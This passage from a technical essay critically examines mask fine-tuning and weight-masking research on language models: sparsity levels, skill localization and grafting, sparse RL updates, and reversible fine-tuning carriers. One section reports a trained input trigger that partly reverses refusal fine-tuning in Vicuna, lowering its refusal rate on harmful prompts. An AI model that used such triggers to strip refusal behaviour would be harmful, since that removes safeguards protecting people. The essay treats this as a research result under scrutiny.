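Zhang and colleagues set the 10% figure by hand. They then tried shares from 2% to 40% and found that 10% worked well for some of the coding models, while smaller shares worked better for instructions. The best share therefore depends on the task, and they did not always use it for their main results.

They also tried masking the whole model, keeping each weight whose score is above −0.035, so the number of weights removed depends on training. On LLaMA2-7B this raised the GSM8K score from 46.9 to 49.0, which is higher than with the four-layer mask. On LLaMA3.1-8B it lowered GSM8K from 77.0 to 74.1 and MATH, a harder mathematics test, from 24.3 to 21.8.

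Using the same threshold for both models does not really apply the same criterion to each. Zhang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.00002 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.000002 for LLaMA3.1-8B. If these rates also applied to the whole-model masks, LLaMA3.1-8B's scores probably changed much less in training, and a threshold of −0.035 would have picked out a different share of its weights. The failure on LLaMA3.1-8B may therefore be weak evidence of how many weights that model can do without.

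### Soft masks in vision-language models

The second set of experiments trains the mask directly on the language model's pretrained weights, without ordinary fine-tuning. A vision-language model has an image encoder that turns a picture into lists of numbers, a small projector that converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model itself. Zhang and colleagues froze all three and trained soft masks over the projector and the language model. Some masks covered only the attention weights, some only the MLP weights, and some both.

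The masks were compared with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, a common method that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA keeps the original matrix fixed and adds a trainable correction, the product of two much thinner matrices. All methods trained for one pass through the same data. The table gives scores on three of the six tests, in the order full fine-tuning / LoRA / soft mask over both kinds of weights. GQA asks questions about the content of pictures, MMMU uses university-level exam questions with images, and TextVQA requires reading text in pictures.

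| Language model | GQA | MMMU | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.3 / 55.6 / 59.5 | 33.3 / 32.0 / 34.8 | 48.2 / 45.5 / 49.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 57.3 / 57.5 / 57.6 | 30.4 / 30.4 / 32.0 | 47.9 / 47.9 / 48.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 60.9 / 58.3 / 61.6 | 31.3 / 29.6 / 31.9 | 50.7 / 48.0 / 52.3 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 60.5 / 59.8 / 61.9 | 38.2 / 37.1 / 39.1 | 56.5 / 53.7 / 57.2 |

Across all six tests and four models, the soft mask beat LoRA in every comparison and full fine-tuning in 23 of 24. On GQA, it beat full fine-tuning by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points for each of these scores, so the smallest margins could be noise. A newer variant of LoRA scored 58.0 on TextVQA with Phi-2, higher than the soft mask.

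The masks had an advantage over full fine-tuning because Zhang and colleagues tuned the masks' settings on MMMU, one of the six tests, but followed existing recipes for full fine-tuning. For each language model, they searched over starting scores and temperatures and chose the combination that did best on MMMU. They also tuned the learning rate on MMMU and found that the masks learned well only at about 0.1. The gains on the other five tests are therefore more reliable evidence than the gain on MMMU.

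The soft mask's advantage over full fine-tuning mostly shrinks in larger models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the soft mask scored 64.9 on GQA against 64.7 for full fine-tuning, although it led by 1.7 points on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test. With Qwen2.5-14B, it led by 0.9 points on GQA. An early version of the paper also gives results for LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but the numbers for the two models are identical, which is almost certainly a copying error.

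A mask over both kinds of weights has a trainable score for 73% of the parameters of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 91% of those of Phi-2, while LoRA trained the equivalent of 7–15% of the model. With so many adjustable numbers, it is perhaps unsurprising that masking can match full fine-tuning, even though it can only weaken connections. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation can come from reorganising knowledge already in the model. The results are compatible with that, but also with the mask building something new out of old weights.

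Zhang and colleagues trained the soft mask once with the sigmoid's true gradient and once with a straight-through estimator. The scores were nearly the same (59.0 and 59.1 on GQA with Qwen2.5-0.5B), so performance does not depend on the exact gradient. The two masks may still have had low values in different places.

### From mask values to a sparsity level

A soft mask has no zeros, so Zhang and colleagues define its sparsity after training as the share of mask values below 0.1. They then train a new hard mask with about that share of zeros, and two more, one with a lower share and one with a higher share. The table lists each group of three scores from lowest to highest sparsity.

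| Language model | Sparsity levels | GQA | MMMU | TextVQA | Soft mask, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01% / 0.05% / 0.1% | 56.1 / 59.1 / 53.0 | 31.7 / 33.8 / 31.4 | 43.9 / 48.0 / 44.8 | 59.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.5% / 1% / 1.5% | 56.2 / 57.5 / 51.2 | 28.1 / 31.6 / 28.2 | 43.1 / 48.2 / 46.2 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 1% / 3% / 5% | 55.1 / 56.5 / 55.4 | 31.4 / 31.8 / 30.7 | 47.2 / 51.4 / 48.9 | 61.4 |
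| Phi-2-2.7B | 0.05% / 0.1% / 0.3% | 61.1 / 62.1 / 60.7 | 37.1 / 38.4 / 35.9 | 56.7 / 56.6 / 55.4 | 62.1 |

Across all six tests, the middle level did best in 23 of 24 cases. The exception was TextVQA with Phi-2, where it fell short of the best result by 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that soft masks "reveal meaningful and interpretable sparse connectivity patterns".

This striking regularity supports the narrower claim that counting low mask values is a useful way to pick a sparsity level. Someone who wants a good hard mask and can do only a few training runs could reasonably start with that count.

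Deleting very few weights can also have a large effect. Before any training on the picture tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 5.7 on GQA. Removing 0.01% of the weights covered by the mask, about 36,000 of 360 million, raised its score to 56.1. However, before that training, the model scored only 3.2 on ScienceQA, far below what guessing among the options would achieve. It was probably failing to answer in the expected form, so part of the improvement may come from learning that form.

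The table is weaker evidence about how many connections the task can do without. It covers only three sparsity levels per model, so the best level for Qwen2.5-0.5B could lie anywhere between 0.01% and 0.1%, and a finer search might reveal several peaks. In Gemma-2B, the chosen level does not come close to matching the soft mask. It scored 56.5 on GQA, below both the soft mask's 61.4 and LoRA's 58.3.

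The steep drop above the chosen level is odd too. Going from 0.05% to 0.1% in Qwen2.5-0.5B removed about 180,000 more weights and lowered the GQA score by 6.1 points. The larger mask could have contained every deletion in the smaller one plus 180,000 relatively harmless ones. Judging by the LLaMA baselines, where arbitrary deletions on a far larger scale often lowered scores by only a few points, such a mask should have done nearly as well as the smaller one, but training did not produce it. Perhaps Qwen2.5-0.5B is more fragile because it is smaller, but it seems at least as likely that the drop comes from how hard-mask training behaves at that setting, in which case the peak would be partly a result of the optimiser.

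### Whether the positions carry over

Even if the soft mask gives the right number of zeros, the hard mask may put them somewhere else. In the picture experiments it removes the weights with scores nearest zero, while the soft mask suppresses those with the most negative scores. Suppose three weights have scores of 7, 0.2 and −6, and the temperature is 2.3, as for Qwen2.5-0.5B:

| Score | Soft mask value | Absolute score | Hard mask removing one of three |
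|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.954 | 7 | Kept |
| 0.2 | 0.522 | 0.2 | Removed |
| −6 | 0.069 | 6 | Kept |

The soft mask nearly removes the third weight, while the hard mask keeps it in full. This would not happen in the LLaMA experiments, where the hard mask kept the weights with the highest signed scores. In practice the hard mask has its own trained scores, so the example shows only that the rules differ. Measuring how far the two masks agree on positions would require comparing them directly.

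A more direct experiment would zero the weights whose soft-mask values fell below 0.1, leave every other weight at full strength and train nothing further. If the model kept most of the soft mask's gain, the positions of those zeroed weights would matter. Otherwise, the gain would have come from the many mask values between 0.1 and 1, which are not included in a count of values below 0.1.

The revised version of the paper also includes a comparison at equal sparsity with Wanda and SparseGPT, two established methods for pruning language models. Wanda ranks each weight by its size times the typical size of its input. SparseGPT removes weights layer by layer and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Neither learns its mask from the new task, so they are sensible controls for the claim that the positions have to be learned.

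The controls appear to retrain the weights, whereas H-MFT trains only the mask. Because the methods differ in what they train as well as in which weights they remove, a better score for H-MFT would not by itself show that it chooses better weights to remove. A fairer control would fix the positions that Wanda chooses and give neither method further training, or give both the same retraining.

### How the count depends on the settings

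The chosen sparsity levels differ by a factor of 60 between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma-2B. It is tempting to conclude that Gemma has far more connections that get in the way. But the soft masks did not start from the same place. With a temperature T, a mask value drops to 0.1 when

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{T}\right)=0.1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=-T\ln 9\approx-2.197\,T.$$

A score that starts at s₀ must therefore fall by s₀ + 2.197T before its weight enters the count. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which starts at 7 with a temperature of 2.3, that is 7 + 5.05, or about 12.1. The settings that Zhang and colleagues report give these distances:

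| Language model | Starting score | Temperature | Fall needed to reach 0.1 | Chosen sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 1% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.3 | 7.9 | 3% |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 9.0 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.0 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 0.05% |

Sparsity is at least ten times lower in the two models whose scores had the furthest to fall than in the other two. The order is not perfect, since Gemma-2B has more low values than TinyLlama even though its scores had further to fall. Four models are too few to establish a relationship, but the settings alone could produce differences of this size.

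If scores drifted at random during training, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, about 15% would fall by 4.1 or more and about 0.13% by 12.1 or more. The counts for two models with these thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 100, even if no deletion made any difference to either model.

Real training is more complicated. TinyLlama's masks start on a flatter part of the sigmoid, which has the opposite effect unless the optimiser rescales the gradients. Zhang and colleagues also found that two settings with the same ratio of starting score to temperature, and so the same starting mask value, did not perform comparably. This makes it more likely that the settings have effects of their own. Training one language model under several settings that perform equally well would show whether the share of mask values below 0.1 stays the same.

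The cut-off of 0.1 is also a choice. At a cut-off of 0.5, a Qwen score would need to fall by only 7 instead of 12.1, and a TinyLlama score by 3 instead of 4.1. This change would raise the count noticeably only if many mask values lie between 0.1 and 0.5, in which case the increase might be much larger for Qwen than for TinyLlama.

An early version of the paper states that the soft masks of all the language models converge on a sparsity of about 1–3%. This is hard to square with the 0.05% and 0.1% used for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-2. The discrepancy matters because that version uses the 3% figure in an argument for why masks should generalise well. The argument measures how many bits it takes to write the model down. Deleting a share p of the weights saves bp bits per weight, where b is the number of bits each weight takes up. Recording which weights are gone costs

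$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per weight. At 8 bits and 3% sparsity, the saving is 0.24 and the cost 0.194, so the masked model is shorter to describe. At 0.05%, the saving is 0.004 and the cost about 0.006, so it is longer. With 8-bit weights the argument works only above a sparsity of roughly 1%. At 16 bits it does work at 0.05%, but by a very small margin. The LLaMA paper makes the same argument with its figure of 2.7%.

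### Which layers and matrices have low values

Zhang and colleagues also look at where the low values are. An attention head uses four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions in the text the head reads from, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix adds the result to the token's running list of numbers.

In the Qwen2.5 models, the attention matrices have a larger share of near-zero mask values than the MLP matrices. The share is highest in the key matrices, followed by the query matrices. The shares shrink as the models get larger, almost vanishing in the value and output matrices. In the LLaMA2 models, the share is higher overall and more evenly spread between attention and MLP. Among their attention matrices, the value matrices have the most near-zero values and the query matrices the fewest. Gemma-2B has many near-zero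 values in its key and value matrices, and Phi-2 has few in any matrix.

Zhang and colleagues interpret these low values as redundancy. They infer that different heads in Qwen2.5 have overlapping keys that the mask can safely remove, that larger Qwen models use their capacity more fully, and that redundancy is more persistent in LLaMA2 than in Qwen2.5.

The comparison between the two families has the same problem with settings. The starting scores and temperatures for the larger models were estimated from those of the corresponding smaller ones. If LLaMA2 took its settings from TinyLlama, its scores had to fall by about 4.1 to reach 0.1, compared with about 12.1 for the Qwen models. That difference alone would lead one to expect a higher share of low values in LLaMA2. Comparisons within one family are safer because the settings are presumably similar, so the finding that Qwen's key matrices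 have more low values than its value matrices needs another explanation.

Without a sparsity penalty, a weight that makes no difference should keep a mask value close to 1, so a value near zero suggests that the weight interfered with the new task rather than that it was redundant. The weight may even have been important for what the language model did before. For example, a high share of low values in the key matrices could mean that working with pictures requires the heads to attend to different positions.

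One could test this fairly easily by restoring the suppressed weights to see whether performance on the picture tasks falls, then zeroing the same weights in the original language model to see whether it gets worse at ordinary text. Redundant weights should make little difference in either test, while weights that interfered with the new task should matter in the first and perhaps in both.

Zhang and colleagues also trained masks on only a few layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama, masking middle layers, such as 8–11, gave the best average performance of these subsets and did almost as well as masking all layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early layers hold features for aligning pictures with text that should stay stable, and that late layers are too specialised to adapt. In Gemma-2B the best layers were near both ends of the middle region, and in Phi-2 they were earlier.

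In the LLaMA text models, masking worked best in layers 0–7 and 20–27, a different pattern from the picture experiments. The results don't contradict each other, since the models, tasks and starting points all differ. But an explanation based on the general role of early layers would have to account for why masking layers 0–3 worked best for instructions in LLaMA2-7B. It is also unclear how well such results locate a function. They show where masking can help, but a change in one layer can compensate for something that happens in another.

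Some of the pattern also appears with larger units. In a trial with one mask value per attention head or MLP neuron on Qwen2.5-0.5B, each run suppressed about 400 neurons, few enough for a researcher to examine one by one, and most were in the middle layers. Performance was lower than with single-weight masks (43.7 against 49.6 on TextVQA), although Zhang and colleagues did not tune the settings for larger units.

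### Other ways of setting sparsity

Counting low soft-mask values is one of several ways to arrive at a sparsity level, and what the level means depends on the method.

When the experimenter sets a fixed target for the number of zeros, as in the LLaMA experiments, that number is not evidence about the model. Comparing targets shows only which of those tried gave the best score.

A threshold on the scores lets the number of masked weights vary between matrices, but that number depends on how far the scores move during training, as with the threshold of −0.035. Counting soft-mask values below 0.1 also applies a threshold to the scores, since each mask value corresponds to exactly one score.

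When training penalizes kept weights, as it does for the masks of Csordás and colleagues, the number of zeros in the mask depends on the penalty's strength, α. If α is too low, the mask keeps weights that the task does not need, and functions may appear to share more of the network than they do. If α is too high, the mask removes essential weights.

The researchers choose α using a mask for the full task that the network originally learned. They raise α until performance begins to drop, then lower it slightly until performance is adequate, for example above 95% of the original. They then use that value to train masks for parts of the task. In experiments on addition and multiplication, the results were not very sensitive to the exact value, and the same value worked in networks with layers of 800 and 2,000 units.

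This has a clear advantage over picking the sparsity with the best score, because the target is a stated level of performance on a task the unmasked network can already do. The experimenter therefore knows what the mask should achieve before looking at how many weights it keeps. The 5% tolerance is still a choice, and a stricter one would keep more weights. Csordás and colleagues also found that the amount of sharing between functions changed with the size of the network, even when a much smaller network could do the task. For this reason, they don't draw conclusions from the amount of sharing alone and rely mainly on how performance changes when they remove the weights.

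The final cut-off also matters less in their case, because most of their probabilities end up close to 0 or 1. So many lie near 0 that they left the smallest values out of one histogram to make the rest visible. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore gives nearly the same mask as 0.1 or 0.9, and the number of kept weights depends mainly on training. A soft mask trained without a penalty has no comparable pressure towards 0. Zhang and colleagues expected their masks to drift towards 0 and 1, but whether 0.1 is a safe cut-off depends on how many values lie in between.

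The two approaches should not be expected to agree, because they have different goals. The penalty reduces the network to the fewest weights that preserve a function, which may be a small part of it, whereas Mask Fine-Tuning deletes weights to improve a model on a new task and may delete only one in two thousand.

### What a peak in performance says about structure

A hard mask can change a model only by deleting weights. If it deletes very few, it can do little to adapt the model to a new task, but if it has to delete many, it must remove some that the task uses. Performance will therefore tend to peak at an intermediate sparsity, whether or not the deleted weights form an interpretable pattern.

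A peak in performance as sparsity increases shows that deleting some weights helps, and roughly how many deletions worked best for that model, task and training setup. Together with the poor results of random masks in the LLaMA experiments, it also shows that the choice of weights matters. It does not show that the same weights would be chosen again, that they belong together, or that the rest of the model works as it did before.

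The location of the peak would be better evidence of structure if it stayed the same when the learning rate, the starting scores and the amount of data changed. The evidence would be stronger still if the gain disappeared both when the deleted weights were restored and when the same number of zeros were moved to other positions in the same matrices. In the later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues describe removing, restoring and exchanging selected connections as future work. They also report that masks from five training runs had similar overall sparsity but differed in individual weights, as one would expect if the training settings largely determine the number of low values and many different sets of deletions work about equally well.

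## Masks over the changes that fine-tuning makes

In Mask Fine-Tuning, the mask multiplies the model's weights, so a 0 deletes a connection. A mask can also multiply the difference between a fine-tuned model and the model it started from. A 0 then returns a weight to its pretrained value, and a 1 keeps its fine-tuned value. Researchers use such masks to locate where fine-tuning added a skill. Sometimes the changes to a few thousand weights are enough to produce nearly all of a new ability, but showing that the ability resides in those weights is much harder.

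### The formula and a small example

Let $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$ be the change that fine-tuning made. The masked model then uses

$$W' = W_{\text{base}} + M\odot\Delta W.$$

A mask of zeros gives the original model and a mask of ones gives the fine-tuned one. Suppose fine-tuning changes a small matrix as follows:

$$W_{\text{base}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0.5&3\end{pmatrix},\quad W_{\text{ft}}=\begin{pmatrix}2.1&-0.2\\0.5&2.9\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.8\\0&-0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

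For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives the outputs 1 and 3.5, and the fine-tuned one gives 1.9 and 3.4. A mask that keeps only the change of 0.8 gives 1.8 and 3.5, so one of the three changes reproduces nearly all of the increase in the first output. But the 1.8 is the sum of 2 and −0.2, and the 2 comes from a weight that the mask marks with a 0.

With a sigmoid mask, the gradient for a score is the product of the loss gradient, the *change* in the weight, and the slope of the sigmoid. The score for a weight that fine-tuning barely changed therefore gets almost no gradient, however large the weight is.

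### Diff pruning

In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning*, Guo, Rush and Kim (2020) aimed to store many fine-tuned versions of one model in less space by saving a short list of weight changes for each task. They started from BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, and trained the changes together with a hard concrete mask, penalizing each changed weight. They then kept the largest 0.5% of the changes, about 1.7 million, and trained those further with the mask fixed.

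The table gives average test scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

| Method | Weights changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.6 |
| Diff pruning | 0.5% | 79.4 |
| Diff pruning with grouped masks | 0.5% | 80.6 |
| Largest changes from full fine-tuning, trained further | 0.5% | 75.5 |
| Last layer only | 3.8% | 68.2 |

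Learning the mask works clearly better than picking the weights that changed most during fine-tuning. Changing only 0.1% of the weights gave a score of 82.5 on the validation data, compared with 85.0 for full fine-tuning.

The grouped version has an extra mask value for each matrix or bias vector (a list of constants that a layer adds to its outputs), which encourages training to leave whole groups unchanged. On the film-review task, it left 64.6% of the 393 groups completely unchanged and scored 94.1, while the ungrouped version left 6.1% unchanged and scored 93.8. The two versions therefore performed almost equally well but produced very different maps of where training added the skill, and the difference between the maps comes from the penalty.

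Guo and colleagues also found that different tasks changed different layers, with some similarity between related tasks. They attributed part of the variation to chance, but some of the pattern recurred when they repeated the training. Diff pruning forces the change to be sparse during training, so the results show that a sparse change can be enough to learn a task, but not where the skill is located after ordinary fine-tuning.

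### Locating a skill after fine-tuning

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, in the ordinary way. They then looked for a small set of the resulting weight changes that would work when copied onto the pretrained model without further training. They call this grafting.

Their mask γ starts from a set of the most-changed weights, γ_base, and the scores S determine which weights to add or drop:

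$$\gamma=\gamma_{\text{base}}\odot\bigl(1-\sigma(S)\bigr)+(1-\gamma_{\text{base}})\odot\sigma(S).$$

All the scores start very low, so the mask starts almost identical to γ_base. There is no sparsity penalty, and training for only 100 steps keeps the mask close to its starting set. The learning rate of ten million is reasonable because the gradients are very small: the sigmoid is nearly flat at the starting scores, and the weight changes are tiny. Both the starting set and the gradient favour weights that changed a lot, so the method could easily miss a small change that matters.

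The resulting regions contained at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500. With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task tested. At very small sizes, regions chosen without mask training, either by taking the most-changed weights or at random, did much worse. For most tasks the regions were concentrated in the middle layers.

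A graft that keeps 95% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy can keep a smaller share of the gain from fine-tuning. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, guessing would score about 50%. Fine-tuning reached 88.0% and the graft 84.7%, so the graft kept 91% of the improvement over guessing. If the pretrained model was already better than guessing, the graft kept even less of the gain.

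The grafted model and the fine-tuned one also gave different answers to about one QNLI question in nine. The calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 10.2 for the fine-tuned model and 1.0 for the grafted one. When Panigrahi and colleagues tested the QNLI models on other datasets for judging whether one statement follows from another, the grafted model did about five points better. They conclude that grafting captures the "core" skill and leaves out overfitting. That seems plausible, but these differences also mean that the discarded 99.99% of the changes substantially affected the model's behaviour.

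Panigrahi and colleagues found small regions that worked well on single tasks when they fine-tuned models with plain gradient descent. They did not find such regions when they used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer, even though the two optimizers produce similar accuracy. Adding a penalty on the total size of the changes during fine-tuning brought the small regions back. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that a skill has a location, because it shows that localization depends on how the model learned the skill. A compact region for sentiment in one model is therefore weak evidence about sentiment in another.

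### Overlap between tasks

Panigrahi and colleagues then fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and learned a separate region for each. The regions had almost no overlap, though there was somewhat more between similar tasks, such as two datasets of reviews.

Low overlap between regions this small is weak evidence for separate skills, because two random sets that each contain 0.01% of the weights would share, on average, only 0.01% of their members. The extra overlap between similar tasks and the effects of grafting are more informative. Grafting one task's region helped that task and a few related ones, but did little for the rest. Combining the regions for several tasks kept about 70% of the accuracy gain on those tasks.

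The region for MRPC, a set of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases, helped with QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, but the region for QQP did not help with MRPC. If each region contained a general skill for recognizing paraphrases, we would expect each to help with the other task. AdamW did produce task-specific regions in this experiment without any penalty, perhaps because learning several tasks together makes the model more likely to separate them.

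### Sparse changes without a mask

Reinforcement learning produces sparse changes without a mask or penalty. In the published models that *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* examined, it left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6–15% unchanged. The changes can be turned into a mask, with 1 for each changed weight and 0 for the rest. Training only the weights marked 1, from the same starting point, produced a model that scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% for training all the weights.

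The share of unchanged weights depends on how one counts them. That paper treats a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. In one of its models, lowering the tolerance to 0.00000001 reduces the unchanged share from 80.8% to 52.5%. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticizes any fixed tolerance, because bfloat16, the 16-bit format that stores these weights, has wider gaps between large numbers than between small ones. With a measure that accounts for this, it finds 53.8% and 36.3% of weights unchanged in two models after reinforcement learning, and 2.8% in a model after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged, but in one of the two models it changes nearly two thirds of them, which is too many to call a "small subnetwork".

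Rounding also affects which weights change. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight has to move by about 0.00003 before its stored value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning needs small learning rates to remain stable. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam would have to move such a weight in the same direction for about ten steps. Training keeps a more precise copy of each weight, so small updates can add up. But although the gradients are dense, many weights never move far enough to change their stored values.

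Near 0.1 the gaps are eight times as wide. The same update may therefore change a small weight but leave a large one unchanged, so the pattern partly reflects which weights were small to begin with. This could explain some of the agreement between runs with different random seeds, which shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* gives a different explanation: models change little when they train on text close to what they already produce. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while training on preferences between unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Both explanations may be right. Telling their effects apart would require using the same learning rate and number of steps in every run.

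The changes also do not consistently fall in one part of the model. In that paper's models they were spread about evenly over the layers, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of them fall in the middle layers. It also finds that supervised fine-tuning moves different models in shared directions, while reinforcement learning does not.

The weights that fine-tuning changes may not be special. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) updates only a random fraction of the entries in each matrix, chosen before training, and concludes that this is enough for reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. If so, when retraining only the weights that changed succeeds, that is weak evidence that the skill could be learned only in those weights.

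### Choosing where to train

Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used a mask to choose which components of a model to train. They compared correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and found the token where the solutions diverged. They then trained a mask over attention heads and MLP neurons to make the correct token more likely than the incorrect one. A 1 in the mask doubled a component's output, and a penalty kept the number of selected components small. They then trained only the selected components, which were between 0.13% and 1.59% of the total.

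The table gives accuracy on new problems, using their better method for finding the token.

| Model | Original | Selected components trained | Any component trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 |

Prakash and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that a small set of components is mainly responsible for correct reasoning. But training without the mask did about as well, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing the right tokens to train on. General-knowledge scores also changed little in most cases, with or without the mask. Training an equally small random set of components would be a better test of whether the mask had found the right ones.

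In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) set out to build a sparse change to a model's weights. They take the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base, and mask whole rows and columns of it. The change to a weight survives only if the mask keeps both its row and its column. They train the mask and the changes together, removing as much as they can while keeping the loss within a set limit. They call what remains a carrier.

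Lin and colleagues tried this with three behaviours in four models. The masks reached a sparsity of 38–84% for refusing harmful requests and for answering every prompt with "I don't know". For writing like Shakespeare they reached 30–55%, and the carriers kept only part of the style. Lin and colleagues infer that style is spread more widely through the model. However, the allowed rise in loss varied from 1% to 50% across models and behaviours, and allowing a larger rise gives a sparser mask. The comparison within Qwen3-0.6B is fairer because the limit was 1% for both refusals and style. Sparsity there was 74% for refusals and 41% for style, which supports the inference.

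Training the mask and the fine-tuned changes together moves the behaviour as well as finding it. When Lin and colleagues kept the fine-tuned changes fixed and trained only the mask, sparsity for refusals in an eight-billion-weight model stopped at 28–34%, compared with 81% when they trained both. The extra training therefore produced the sparser set of changes, which does not show where the behaviour was beforehand.

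Lin and colleagues describe their carriers as necessary "by construction". Every weight outside the carrier has its original value, so undoing the carrier's changes restores the base model. The same is true of the complete set of changes from ordinary fine-tuning, and it does not show that any particular part of the carrier is necessary. The base model may also already have much of the behaviour. The sparsest carrier for refusals was in Vicuna-7B, which refused 76.5% of the harmful test prompts before fine-tuning and 98.0% with the carrier. Most of whatever makes Vicuna refuse must be in weights that are not part of the carrier.

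A short sequence of artificial input vectors, called a trigger, was trained to reverse a behaviour without editing weights, by bringing the carrier's activity and the model's output back towards those of the base model. With the trigger, refusals in Vicuna fell to 74.5%. The same kind of trigger worked less well on ordinary fine-tuned models, which ended up further from their base models in all six comparisons.

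Lin and colleagues attribute this to the sparse structure. But removing the part of the training objective that targets the carrier made little consistent difference. The result was further from the base model in two cases, closer in three and the same in one. Perhaps the models with carriers were closer to their base models from the start. In Mistral-7B, ordinary fine-tuning for refusals lowered a general knowledge score from 59.8 to 50.1, whereas the model with the carrier scored 57.0.

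### From sufficient changes to the location of a skill

Suppose a pretrained model already has a neuron that responds to favourable reviews but has no effect on the answer. Fine-tuning could teach the model to classify reviews by changing only the weight that connects this neuron to the output. A mask over the changes would correctly identify that weight. But the model would still distinguish good reviews from bad ones using the thousands of unchanged weights that feed the neuron.

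Panigrahi and colleagues have evidence that real skills depend on unchanged weights in this way. A region containing 0.01% of the weights can be enough for a skill when the other weights keep their pretrained values. When they set the other weights to zero instead, even regions containing 90% of the weights failed without retraining. This does not show which unchanged weights the skill uses, since zeroing a tenth of a model may damage its handling of language in general.

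Other sets of changes may work just as well. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) removes 90% or 99% of the changes at random and multiplies the rest by 10 or 100 to compensate, and performance stays comparable to that of the fine-tuned model. For example, if 1,000 changes each add 0.001 to a score, they add 1 in total, and so do any 100 of them multiplied by 10. Someone who tested only one such set could conclude that the skill is located in those 100 weights, although any other 100 would have worked too.

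The random regions that Panigrahi and colleagues tested failed, but they were much smaller and were not rescaled in this way. Their result still shows that some tiny sets of existing changes are far better than others. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) shows that this advantage can disappear when the weights can be trained. Training small random sets of weights gave results comparable to those of standard methods, provided the learning rate was high enough. The best rate was as high as 0.1 when training only 0.001% of the weights.

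As with a circuit, removing the region should destroy the skill. Here that means undoing its changes and keeping all the others:

$$W'' = W_{\text{ft}} - M\odot\Delta W.$$

If the skill survives when the marked changes are undone, the other changes are sufficient too. Suppose a correct answer requires a score of at least 0.4, and two separate groups of changes each add 0.5. Grafting either group alone produces a correct answer, and undoing either one leaves the answer correct. A mask trained to find the smallest sufficient set would mark only one group, with no sign that the other exists.

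A region that passed both tests would show where fine-tuning made the decisive change. The skill also relies on weights that fine-tuning left unchanged, and finding those requires a mask over the full weights, trained to remove the weights the skill doesn't need.

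## Experiments that train a mask to isolate a known function

The best evidence that a mask can locate a function comes from experiments in which researchers choose the function in advance. They take a network that can already do two things, such as adding and multiplying, and train a mask to keep only the weights needed for one of them. They then test the kept and removed weights separately. In several small networks, the two functions depended on largely separate weights. These experiments show much less about how the weights carry out either function.

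### Testing the kept weights and the rest

If $M$ is a hard mask trained for function A, the inverted mask $1-M$ keeps exactly the weights that $M$ removes:

$$W_{\text{kept}}=W\odot M,\qquad W_{\text{rest}}=W\odot(1-M).$$

Suppose the network also performs a function B. If A has its own weights, the weights the mask keeps should perform A but not B, and the remaining weights should perform B but not A.

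The weights kept for A will often fail at B because training penalizes every weight that A does not need, which removes most of what B needs. Testing the rest of the network, which the inverted mask keeps, is more informative. If it can still do A, the network has another way to do A that the mask missed. If it fails at both, A and B may share weights, or removing so many weights may have damaged the network in general. Csordás and colleagues note that the inverted mask is useful only for functions with entirely separate weights, since B can fail because of a few shared ones.

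### Addition and multiplication

Csordás and colleagues trained two networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers and give the last two digits of the result, with an extra input specifying the operation. One was a five-layer feedforward network, which passes numbers through its layers in order, and the other was an LSTM, which works in steps and carries a memory from each step to the next. The researchers then froze the weights and trained one mask on additions and another on multiplications.

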